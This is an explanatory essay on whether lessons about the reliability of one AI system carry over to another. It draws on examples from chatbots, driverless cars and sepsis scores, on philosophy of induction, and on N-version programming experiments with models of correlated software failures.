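# Whether the failures of one AI system predict the failures of another

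## What an AI system consists of and what a lesson about reliability is

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to software that works out an answer, a forecast or an action from the input it receives. In most AI systems today, developers trained the central component on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. AI includes chatbots, the software in driverless cars, and programs that estimate how likely a hospital patient is to fall seriously ill.

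When one AI system fails, people often take the failure as evidence about others. Someone who has read that a chatbot invented a court case may trust a driverless car less. Commentators disagree about how far AI systems work on common principles. Testing whether the inference is sound requires knowing what the two systems have in common and exactly what lesson the person is applying from one to the other.

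### Three systems with one name

The European Union's AI Act has a single definition that covers the risk score, the chatbot and the car, though the three are less alike internally. As quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the definition includes all three by listing "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as possible outputs.

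A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the components around the model. The operator usually supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. The system may also include a database from which the software fetches documents to add to the question, a "temperature" setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and filters that block certain questions or replies.

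Waymo runs driverless taxis. Their software uses two networks side by side, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to represent the objects around the car. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, deals with scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A "world decoder" uses the output of both networks to propose a path. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also lists text prompts among the inputs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the company's detailed maps to the inputs and describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

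The hospital's risk score is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose medical-record software many American hospitals use. Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that damages the organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 and recomputes it every 15 minutes. The current version uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When a score passes the threshold the health system has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

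| | Chatbot | Driving software | Sepsis score | What two or more share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | User's text, system prompt, fetched documents | Camera, lidar and radar signals, maps, text prompts | 66 features from the patient's record | Chatbot and car: text |
| Outputs | Text | A path for the car, forecasts of other road users | A number from 0 to 100 | Car and score: forecasts |
| Training data | Large collections of text, then examples of good replies | Recorded and simulated drives | Records of past patients | Chatbot and car: possibly Gemini's data (see below) |
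| Training objective | Predict the next token, then answer as a good assistant would | Match good driving, earn rewards in simulation | Predict who will develop sepsis | All: less error on examples |
| Architecture | Transformer (a type of neural network) | Several neural networks, transformers among them | Many small decision trees added together | Chatbot and car: transformers |
| Surrounding software | Prompt, database, filters | Validation layer, mapping system | Medical-record software, alert threshold | All: some check or cut-off after the model |
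| People | Whoever types the question | Passengers and other road users | Doctors and nurses | Chatbot and score: a person can weigh the output before acting |

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, and Google's chatbot runs on it. Waymo says that it trained the vision-language part of its software "using Gemini", which could mean that this part began as a copy of Gemini or only that it learned from Gemini's outputs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats this part as Gemini itself. Waymo has also built a research driving model directly on a model of this kind. *EMMA* (2024) describes how it turns raw camera data into driving paths and represents everything else, such as positions on the road, as ordinary text. So a car's software and a chatbot may have been developed from the same model. The sepsis score shares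 no such origin with either, even though it seems no more different from a chatbot than a car does.

### How training works, and where the model ends

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. It contains adjustable numbers, the parameters, and training sets them. Engineers collect examples, each an input together with the output they want for it. They run the inputs through the model, measure how far its outputs miss, and change the parameters so that the average miss shrinks. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

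$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(m_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $y_i$ the wanted output, $m_\theta(x_i)$ the output that the model returns, and $\ell$ the penalty for the difference.

One example in *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare road scenes from Waymo's open dataset, consists of video from eight cameras, a command giving the direction to take, and the path the car followed over the next five seconds. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token. For a sepsis score, the input is a row of measurements and the desired output is whether the patient later developed sepsis.

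How the parameters change depends on the architecture. In a neural network, an error signal travels backwards, and each parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Understanding AI describes such signals passing from Waymo's decoder into both networks that feed it. The current sepsis score consists of gradient-boosted trees. Training adds one small decision tree at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

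Training can also happen in stages. Chatbot developers first train on a large body of text to produce a base model, a large model that they or others can develop into further models. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower examples. Waymo adds reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties in place of a recorded answer. It also uses distillation, in which a model small enough to run in the car learns from one that is too large to fit. A model's method consists of its architecture, training objective, training data and training procedure.

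The sum above measures only agreement with the training examples. If a cue happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, parameters that use the cue can lower the average error as much as parameters that capture the real reason for the answer. A cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world is called a shortcut.

An AI system is a model together with the software, data feeds, people and procedures around it in use. Sun and colleagues count the trained parameters and their architecture as part of the model, and the system prompt, document database and interface as parts of the wider system. Filters can belong to either, depending on whether they have trained parameters of their own. Companies blur this distinction when they sell the whole system as "a model". OpenAI called its documentation for GPT-3 a "Model Card" and switched to "System Card"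 with GPT-4, as the products grew. Sun and colleagues' proposed definition does not mention people, which suits lawyers who have to assign duties to companies. An assessment of reliability has to include people, because even a correct alert doesn't help a patient if nobody reads it.

### Failure, reliability and distribution shift

A failure is any output or action that doesn't meet the system's requirements, which come from outside the model. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended an alert threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of its sepsis score, but health systems choose their own. The same score of 30 for a septic patient triggers an alert in a hospital that uses a threshold of 25 but not in one that uses 35.

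The US standards institute NIST uses an international definition, in which reliability is an item's ability to do what it should without failing, over a set period and in set conditions. In a draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reliability is a measurable level of this ability. The usual measure is the probability of working without failure under stated conditions of use. If a system fails on a fraction $r$ of its uses, independently each time, the chance of $n$ uses in a row without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a thousand uses in a row without a failure is about 37%.

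The conditions matter as much as the system. Let $p(x)$ be the share of uses in which input $x$ turns up, and $f(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it. Then

$$r=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

and $r$ can double without any change in the system, simply because hard inputs have become more common. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Waymo had it in mind with the vision-language component, which the company credits with helping in situations "far outside its standard training data".

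### Five grades of lesson

A reliability lesson is anything someone learns from one system's failures and applies to another system. These lessons have five levels, from specific to general: a failing input, a failure rate, a failure type, a cause and a remedy. A lesson at one level may apply to the second system even if a lesson at another level does not.

A hospital called Northside uses a sepsis score. On a Saturday night, a 71-year-old woman arrives with an infection. Her score stays at 6, no alert appears, and by morning she is in intensive care. Engineers find that nobody had ordered a lactate test, a blood test that helps detect sepsis, and that the model lowers the score when that result is missing. In the training records, doctors had mostly ordered the test when they already feared sepsis, so patients without a result were mostly well. But at weekends Northside is short of staff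 and orders fewer tests for everyone.

Her record is a failing input. Another hospital with an identical copy of the model will also get 6 for it if its software feeds in the numbers the same way. A copy fine-tuned on local patients or a rival company's score might return something else, and someone has to run the record to find out. The driving software cannot accept the record as input.

A model's failure rate can differ between two hospitals even when the same inputs make it fail at both. Suppose the model misses 40% of septic patients who have no lactate result and 10% of those who have one. At Northside, 20% of septic patients lack the result, so the model misses 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% of all septic patients. At a second hospital with the identical model, 60% lack the result, so the model misses 28%. A failure rate from a hospital has no meaning for a car, because one counts failures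 per patient and the other per mile. Even for a single sepsis score, there is more than one possible unit. Tuttle and colleagues distinguish counting by patient from counting by each separate prediction.

The type of failure in this case is reliance on a shortcut, in which the system treats a missing measurement as a good sign. Systems with other inputs and other methods could fail in the same way. A chatbot summarising a medical file could write "no allergies" because the file mentions none. Driving software could treat a stretch of road as empty because no signal came back from it. A car's operator who knows about this type of failure knows what to look for, but not how often it happens in the car, or whether it happens at all.

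The Northside fault comes from how the records were made, since only worried doctors ordered the test. Any model trained on those records could have the same fault, whatever its architecture, unless its developers correct for it. This cause does not apply to the car, because its cameras record the road whether or not anyone is worried. If the driving software does treat missing data as a sign that the road is empty, it does so for a different reason.

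Northside could order the lactate test for every patient on arrival, which would help only scores that use lactate. Alternatively, the software could withhold the score while a key measurement is missing and alert the nurse that it is doing so. This second remedy applies more widely than the cause does, since a car can also slow down when a sensor fails for any reason. The developer of the real sepsis score recommended a similar rule, which Wong and colleagues followed by discarding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available. But withholding scores could do harm at an otherwise very similar hospital whose laboratory takes six hours, because patients there would have no score during the hours when they most needed one.

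### Ways in which two systems can be alike

Whether a lesson carries over presumably depends on what the two systems share, though that is something to measure and not to take for granted. They can share:

- a name, either a broad one such as "AI" or that of a product;
- a task, as the cars of Waymo and its competitors Tesla and Wayve do;
- a learning principle, such as adjusting parameters to reduce error on examples, which the chatbot, the car and the sepsis score have in common;
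- training data, in whole or in part, as when two developers collect text from the same websites;
- a base model, as with two hospitals that each fine-tune the sepsis score on their own past patients;
- a recipe, meaning the entire method. Two training runs of one recipe can still end with different parameters, because the runs usually begin from different random numbers.

Several of these are matters of degree. Understanding AI argues that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have converged on much the same approach, using transformers and error signals that reach every part of the network, although Waymo keeps a separate module for its lidar, while Tesla and Wayve each describe theirs as a single network.

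Systems that are alike in one respect can differ in others. Epic's first sepsis score, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The 2022 version uses decision trees but has the same name and task. Both versions were still in use in August 2025, when Epic counted 95 health care organisations on the new one and more than 100 on the old, according to Wong and colleagues. A news story about a failure of "the Epic sepsis score" could therefore be about either version.

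## The argument from the shared name

The two versions of Epic's sepsis score have the same name and the same task but different methods. Some researchers think the label "AI" misleads people in the same way on a much larger scale. Their position amounts to an argument in three steps:

1. A lesson carries over from one system to another only if both share whatever caused the failure.
2. Systems called AI share little beyond the name.
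3. So lessons rarely carry over from one AI system to another.

The researchers who come closest to this argument word it somewhat differently and argue mainly for the second step. They object to all general statements about AI, including those about its reliability.

### AI as an umbrella term

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, calls AI "an umbrella term" for "a collection of loosely related technologies". It imagines a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. A commentator quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* adds that almost any statement about "vehicles" would be true of only a small fraction of them.

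Narayanan and Kapoor mainly distinguish generative AI, such as ChatGPT, from predictive AI, which forecasts things like whether a person will repay a loan or commit a crime while on bail. In Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'*, an interview with both, Kapoor says that the technologies called AI "often have nothing to do with each other" and that predictive AI uses tools that are decades old. Narayanan says that ChatGPT has very little in common with the software a bank uses for credit scores. They worry as much about people assuming that one technology's successes carry over to another as about people assuming that its failures do. The progress of chatbots, for example, is no reason to trust a hiring tool that claims to predict a candidate's performance from a 30-second video.

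The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar case from the history of the term. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, and she says it was a marketing term even then, covering diverse problems. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. She argues that grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. In her view they are separate, "purpose-built" systems, even if some use similar components.

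That last concession weakens the argument, because two products that contain the same component may also contain the same fault. "Purpose-built" describes what the developers wanted a product to do, and products with different purposes can still share a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves generalise from one system to others. They are sceptical of software for bail, hiring and health insurance, although these tools come from different companies and learn from different data, because all of them try to predict people's futures, which is hard with any software. Epic claimed an accuracy of roughly 83% for its sepsis score, but a hospital system later measured much less, and from this they conclude that organisations should test predictive tools on their own populations. So they object to "AI" as the group to generalise over, and offer "predictions about people" as a better one.

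### Cummings's five lessons

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, takes the opposite view. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she writes that driving software rests on "the same principles as ChatGPT". A language model guesses the next word from statistical patterns and recent words, and driving software guesses the next steering input in much the same way. In her view, neither understands the situation it is in. She treats the public failures of self-driving cars as a warning about AI in general.

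Her argument requires only that learning from examples leads to typical kinds of failure when the world differs from the examples, so a car and a chatbot need not share any code. She draws five lessons, some of which apply more widely than others.

**Human error moves from the driver to the programmer.** Cummings lists crashes that she blames on faulty software, including a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in 2022. Both the cause and the remedy could apply to a chatbot, since people who write complex software make mistakes and testing finds some of them. But they apply just as well to payroll software with no trained component. The car and the chatbot share this weakness because both run on software, and no particular bug passes from one to the other.

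Cummings's example of AI failing in ways that are hard to predict is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* later reported 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas. These counts aren't failure rates, because they don't account for how many cars were on the road or how far they drove. Cummings also reports phantom braking in cars from many manufacturers, which is better evidence that driving systems share a type of failure.

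Cummings extends the lesson to chatbots by comparing two kinds of sensitivity. A car can behave differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and a chatbot's reply changes when the user reorders the words of a prompt. Both could be the same type of failure, in which a change that should not matter alters the output. Phantom braking may or may not belong to this type. Cummings calls its cause a mystery, so there is no known cause or remedy to apply to a chatbot.

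**Statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.** In June 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco began a left turn and stopped in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although the car was going too fast to do so. The car hit the taxi, and people in both were injured. Cummings concludes that neural networks struggle when the world does not match their training data, and that language models will too. It is plausible that both driving models and language models make errors under this kind of distribution shift, because both learn by matching examples. She also claims that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough. The crash provides almost no evidence for that claim, which has to be tested on language models.

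**Developers must maintain AI after they release it.** In March 2023 a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had discarded lidar data that showed the true position. Cummings uses the crash to explain "model drift", in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. The cause of drift applies more widely than the rest of the lesson. Unless developers update a model, its parameters stay fixed while the world changes. That is true of a chatbot trained before last week's news and of a sepsis score built from decision trees. Retraining is a remedy for all of them, but a schedule that suits a car won't suit a hospital, and a chatbot can also fetch recent documents without retraining.

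AI affects the wider system around it. Driverless cars stop when they cannot resolve an uncertainty, and stopped cars have blocked streets and emergency vehicles. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. Many copies of any product that relies on a central server, including a chatbot, could likewise stop at once. But a chatbot that stops answering doesn't obstruct emergency vehicles, so stopping when in doubt is a safer remedy for most chatbots than for cars.

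Cummings's evidence is about the types, causes and remedies of failure, where the umbrella-term argument is weakest. None of the five lessons concerns a failing input or a failure rate, the two most specific grades.

### Lessons that depend on people

Cummings returned to the subject in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), where she says that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design". She says a chatbot therefore gives different answers to the same question, and that people in medicine, transport and defence don't appreciate how this raises the chance of a wrong answer. But much of a chatbot's variation comes from its temperature setting, which is part of the software around the model. A trained network given the same input and run in the same way normally returns the same output, apart from small rounding differences. A car's object detector could therefore lack this weakness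 even if it is also a neural network.

The interview also contains a lesson that carries over from a system without AI. Cummings flew F-18s, in which a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. About one person a month died during her three years on them, and she attributes all of those deaths to problems between human and machine. She now applies lessons from aviation to cars. When her team put people in a driving simulator for four hours, their brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving. A car that relies on its driver to step in therefore needs some way to detect whether the driver is paying attention. The lesson carries over because a person must supervise a machine in both the jet and the car.

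Chu (2026), in *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries*, relies on the same fact about people. Daniel Chu is chief product officer of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and used to work at Waymo and Google. He prepared these slides as a keynote for a workshop of the National Cancer Policy Forum, which meets under the US National Academies. They present his own argument and aren't a finding of the Academies. He lists five lessons that, he claims, "transfer directly" from driverless taxis to AI for cancer:

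- avoid misleading measures of performance;
- improve the average case but design for the rare ones;
- collect clean data and simulate what is too rare to observe;
- write a formal safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a defined use;
- adjust oversight as evidence arrives instead of regulating early.

All five are about managing and measuring a system, so they are mostly remedies. The first has the clearest mechanism. Some US states judged driverless cars by miles per disengagement, the distance a car covers before the test driver takes over. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so the number can change while the software stays the same. Chu sees the same defect in counting how often doctors override a cancer tool. Both measures mix the machine's performance with the habits of the person watching it, and this shared source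 of error has nothing to do with common architecture or data.

Other parts of the slides are analogies. Chu compares unusual road scenes to rare tumours, and sensor noise to artefacts in medical images, but gives no results from any cancer tool. One of his remedies may also work less well in medicine. He explains that people stop noticing errors once errors become rare, and that Waymo responded by replacing constant human monitoring with remote monitoring and automatic anomaly detection. A hospital that copied Waymo could go without correction for much longer, because a missed tumour may take years to discover, while a crash is obvious at once.

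Chu and Cummings draw opposite lessons from the same industry. Cummings wants agencies to set limits early and not to defer to companies. Chu praises Arizona's permissive approach and blames early rules in California for driving companies away. He also cites Waymo's own figures of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 200 million driverless miles, while most of Cummings's cases are from 2021 to 2023 and several involve Cruise. Each has picked the part of the record that supports their view, so someone who wants to apply the lessons of driverless cars to cancer software must first decide which part to rely on.

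### Does a lesson need a shared cause?

Philosophers of science have long asked when a finding about some members of a group supports a claim about the rest. Those discussed here wrote about examples such as minerals, money and pain, not the reliability of AI. Applying their arguments to AI systems goes beyond what they wrote.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares the inference that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", yet only the inference about bismuth is safe. According to Norton, this is because samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that inferences of this kind are justified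 by facts that hold in their own domains, not by their form alone, and that people can reduce the risk of error by learning more of those facts.

By this standard, "AI" looks like wax, and identical copies of one sepsis score on identical inputs look like bismuth. But whether we can generalize from one member of a group to another depends on the property as well as the group. Waxes melt at different temperatures, yet anyone who has seen a few candles burn can reasonably expect the next one to burn too. Similarly, "AI systems" could be a useless group for predicting failure rates but a decent one for predicting that an unmaintained model will go out of date.

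Norton's theory also shows that step 1 of the argument is too strict. Suppose an inspector picks 40 of a country's 1,000 hospital AI tools at random and finds that 30 perform worse than their makers claimed. Because she picked at random, she can expect roughly three quarters of the others to do the same, even if every tool falls short for a different reason. Some remedies don't need a shared cause either, such as slowing down or withholding a score when an input is missing. However, people who generalise from a chatbot's mistake in the news lack the inspector's justification, because news outlets don't choose failures at random.

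Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives the sceptics more support. "Jade" turned out to be the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of samples have confirmed that jade is green, and we then discover that all of them were jadeite. They would be no evidence about nephrite, although every sample was jade.

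Kim supports this with a general argument. If things of kind F that have property G confirmed the statement "everything that is F or H has G", they would also confirm "every H has G", which follows from it. Observations of F would then confirm claims about any H, which is absurd. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives the example of 50,000 arthritis patients whom ibuprofen has helped. All of them belong to the group "people with arthritis or lupus", but nobody learns from them whether ibuprofen helps with lupus. Likewise, 50,000 invented citations from chatbots fit the statement "chatbots and sepsis scores make things up" but provide no evidence about sepsis scores.

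Kim also points out that emeralds can be divided into African and non-African ones, yet "all emeralds are green" remains a sound generalisation because both groups are alike in the way that matters. So dividing a group in two doesn't show that findings about one half are irrelevant to the other. Chess programs and language models are certainly different, but Bender's list of technologies doesn't show whether they differ like jadeite and nephrite or like emeralds from two continents, which depends on the failure in question.

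Kim applied his argument to pain. If different mechanisms produce pain in humans and in Martians, a psychological law that holds for humans gives no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. Millikan (1999) similarly concludes in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms stand for functions that many different mechanisms can perform, the psychology of humans and the psychology of robots are different sciences.

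Jerry Fodor, whose earlier work Kim had attacked, replied in *Special sciences* (1997). Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009) quotes Fodor's central point, that there are "reliable macro-level regularities" whose underlying mechanisms are physically quite different. One of Fodor's examples is Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the better kind and spend the worse. The law holds for money made of many different materials. Loewer rejects Fodor's deeper claim that such laws are something over and above physics, but one can accept that the pattern is real without accepting that claim.

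Money made of different materials can follow the same law because people face the same incentive whatever the material. Training may play a similar role in AI, since it can reward shortcuts in both a transformer and a set of decision trees. If so, a chatbot and a sepsis score would share a type of failure despite having almost nothing else in common. Experiments on different tasks are needed to show whether this happens.

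Block offers a way to combine the two positions. If a glitch in a program causes an error, the explanation applies to every computer that runs the program, whatever its hardware. If vibration causes the error, the explanation depends on the hardware instead. Whether two machines are alike can therefore depend on the lesson being drawn. Step 1 becomes defensible if it requires only some fact that connects the two systems for the particular lesson. That fact is most often a shared cause, but it can also be random sampling, a shared task or the limits of human attention.

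### What cars, robots and chatbots now share

Some pairs of AI systems do share little beyond the name, such as a chatbot and the sepsis score, or ChatGPT and the credit score that Narayanan contrasts with it.

It is much less true of chatbots and cars. Even in 2023, Narayanan described ChatGPT in The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* as technologically "pretty similar" to image generators and related to the AI used for perception, such as software that tells a cat from a dog. Recognising objects is a large part of a driverless car's task. The similarity has since grown. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all use transformers, and Waymo has used Gemini in training. Robots have also become more similar to chatbots. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which it built by adding physical actions to the outputs of Gemini 2.0.

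Two developers who both use transformers share the weaknesses of that architecture, even if they train their models separately. If they start from the same base model, their systems also begin with the same parameters, including any mistaken associations in them, though later training may remove some. Suppose a base model misclassified steam from a manhole as a solid object. A chatbot built on it would describe a photograph of the street wrongly, and a car built on it might brake unnecessarily. But if the car also had radar, which steam barely affects, the radar data could correct the mistake before the car braked. So even a failure that comes from the shared base model need not appear in both systems.

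Whether "rarely" in the conclusion is right depends on which systems one compares. Bender's list contains one example for each task, so any two systems on it look different. But if six out of ten products use the same base model, both products use that model in 15 of the 45 possible pairs, or a third. As more companies build on a few large models, the proportion of such pairs rises.

The argument also doesn't justify the step from "little" to "nothing". Two sepsis scores from rival companies could share only their training records, and at Northside the fault was in the training records. How often such scores miss the same patients has to be measured.

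## How to measure whether two systems fail together

Suppose two sepsis scores each miss 5% of septic patients. If they miss different patients, a hospital that runs both can catch most of what either one misses, and a miss by one score is little reason to worry about the other. If they miss the same patients, running both adds almost nothing. Each score's failure rate is 5% in either case, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to run both scores on the same patients and count the patients both miss. Software engineers worked out how to do this in the 1980s for ordinary programs with no trained component.

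### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The engineers were studying N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Writing several versions is expensive, but language models have recently made code cheap enough for people to try it again. The method is attractive because, if two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two programs in this way to control its slats and flaps.

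Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program or if it caused a run-time error.

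Individually the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one version failed, and on two inputs eight of them did. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$ and failures are independent, the probability that more than one version fails on an input is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

where the product is the probability that none fails and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, this gives about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of what they observed. Their test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

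Pairs of versions differed widely in how often they failed together. One Irvine version failed on only 936 of the million inputs, but those included all 323 on which one Virginia version failed. Another Irvine version failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia version failed on any of them.

Versions with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson also report that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the programs. So two systems can share a mistake or share failing inputs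 without sharing both.

### The dispute

That later paper is Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. It answers Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The objections below are as Knight and Leveson quote them.

The critics said the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiment at UCLA had produced different results. Six teams there had written a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

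Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test. They also pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, not joint failures, and had never tested for independence. This is the stronger reply, because the cosine mistake shows how far the number of identical faults can differ from the number of joint failures. Later testing also found five faults in the UCLA programs, two of which were identical.

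The best evidence comes from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 versions from four universities and 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently, and Kelly was in the group that analyzed them. The check wasn't fully independent of Knight and Leveson, because Knight co-wrote the published paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The programmers in both experiments were students writing small programs, so neither experiment shows how strongly failures are correlated in professional work. But the critics had no data showing that a stricter process removes the correlation, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not help much.

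Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, and using three of their versions together did reduce failures, though by much less than independence would predict. Averaged over all possible groups of three, a majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for groups of three would have been about one.

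### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why versions written without any contact should still fail together. Imagine all the programs that teams might write by a given method, some more likely than others. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program drawn at random from this collection fails on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call $\theta$ the difficulty function. If $p(x)$ is again the share of uses in which input $x$ turns up, the average failure rate of a program made by this method is

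$$E[\theta]=\sum_x p(x)\,\theta(x)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often they occur.

Now take two programs from separate teams. On one particular input $x$, the teams' separate work means that both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)\times\theta(x)$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\sum_x p(x)\,\theta(x)^2=E[\theta^2]$$

The variance of $\theta$ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is the average squared distance from the mean, $E[(\theta-E[\theta])^2]$, which multiplies out to $E[\theta^2]-(E[\theta])^2$. Therefore

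$$P(\text{both fail})=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs made by the same method will on average fail together more often than chance, even if no programmer has copied another's mistake.

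Dividing by $E[\theta]$ gives the probability that one program fails on an input where the other has already failed:

$$P(\text{one fails}\mid\text{the other failed})=E[\theta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

This is higher than $E[\theta]$ because a failure is evidence that the input was hard. The variance term can be large. In Knight and Leveson's counts, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only half an input in a million, so variation in difficulty accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

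Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers can rarely estimate $\theta$ for a real project, because that would take many separately written versions. Estimating it is easier in principle for trained models, because a developer can repeat the training with different random seeds and count how many of the resulting models fail on each input. Repeating the training is very expensive for the largest models.

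### Two methods instead of one

Rival AI systems usually come from different methods, and an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a system made by method A fails on input $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for method B. On a given input both fail with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and averaging over inputs gives

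$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is the average of $(\theta_A-E[\theta_A])(\theta_B-E[\theta_B])$. An input adds a positive amount if it is harder than average for both methods or easier than average for both, and a negative amount if it is harder than average for one and easier than average for the other. Suppose a camera-based driving system fails mostly at night and a lidar-based one mostly in heavy spray. If enough inputs are night or heavy-spray scenes, the covariance is negative and the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If both methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance of that function and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

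There is little evidence of negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call theYet second experiment contrived. They also caution against choosing a partner system only because it is different. Method B may fail on quite different inputs from method A but be so unreliable that an A system and a B system fail together more often than two A systems would.

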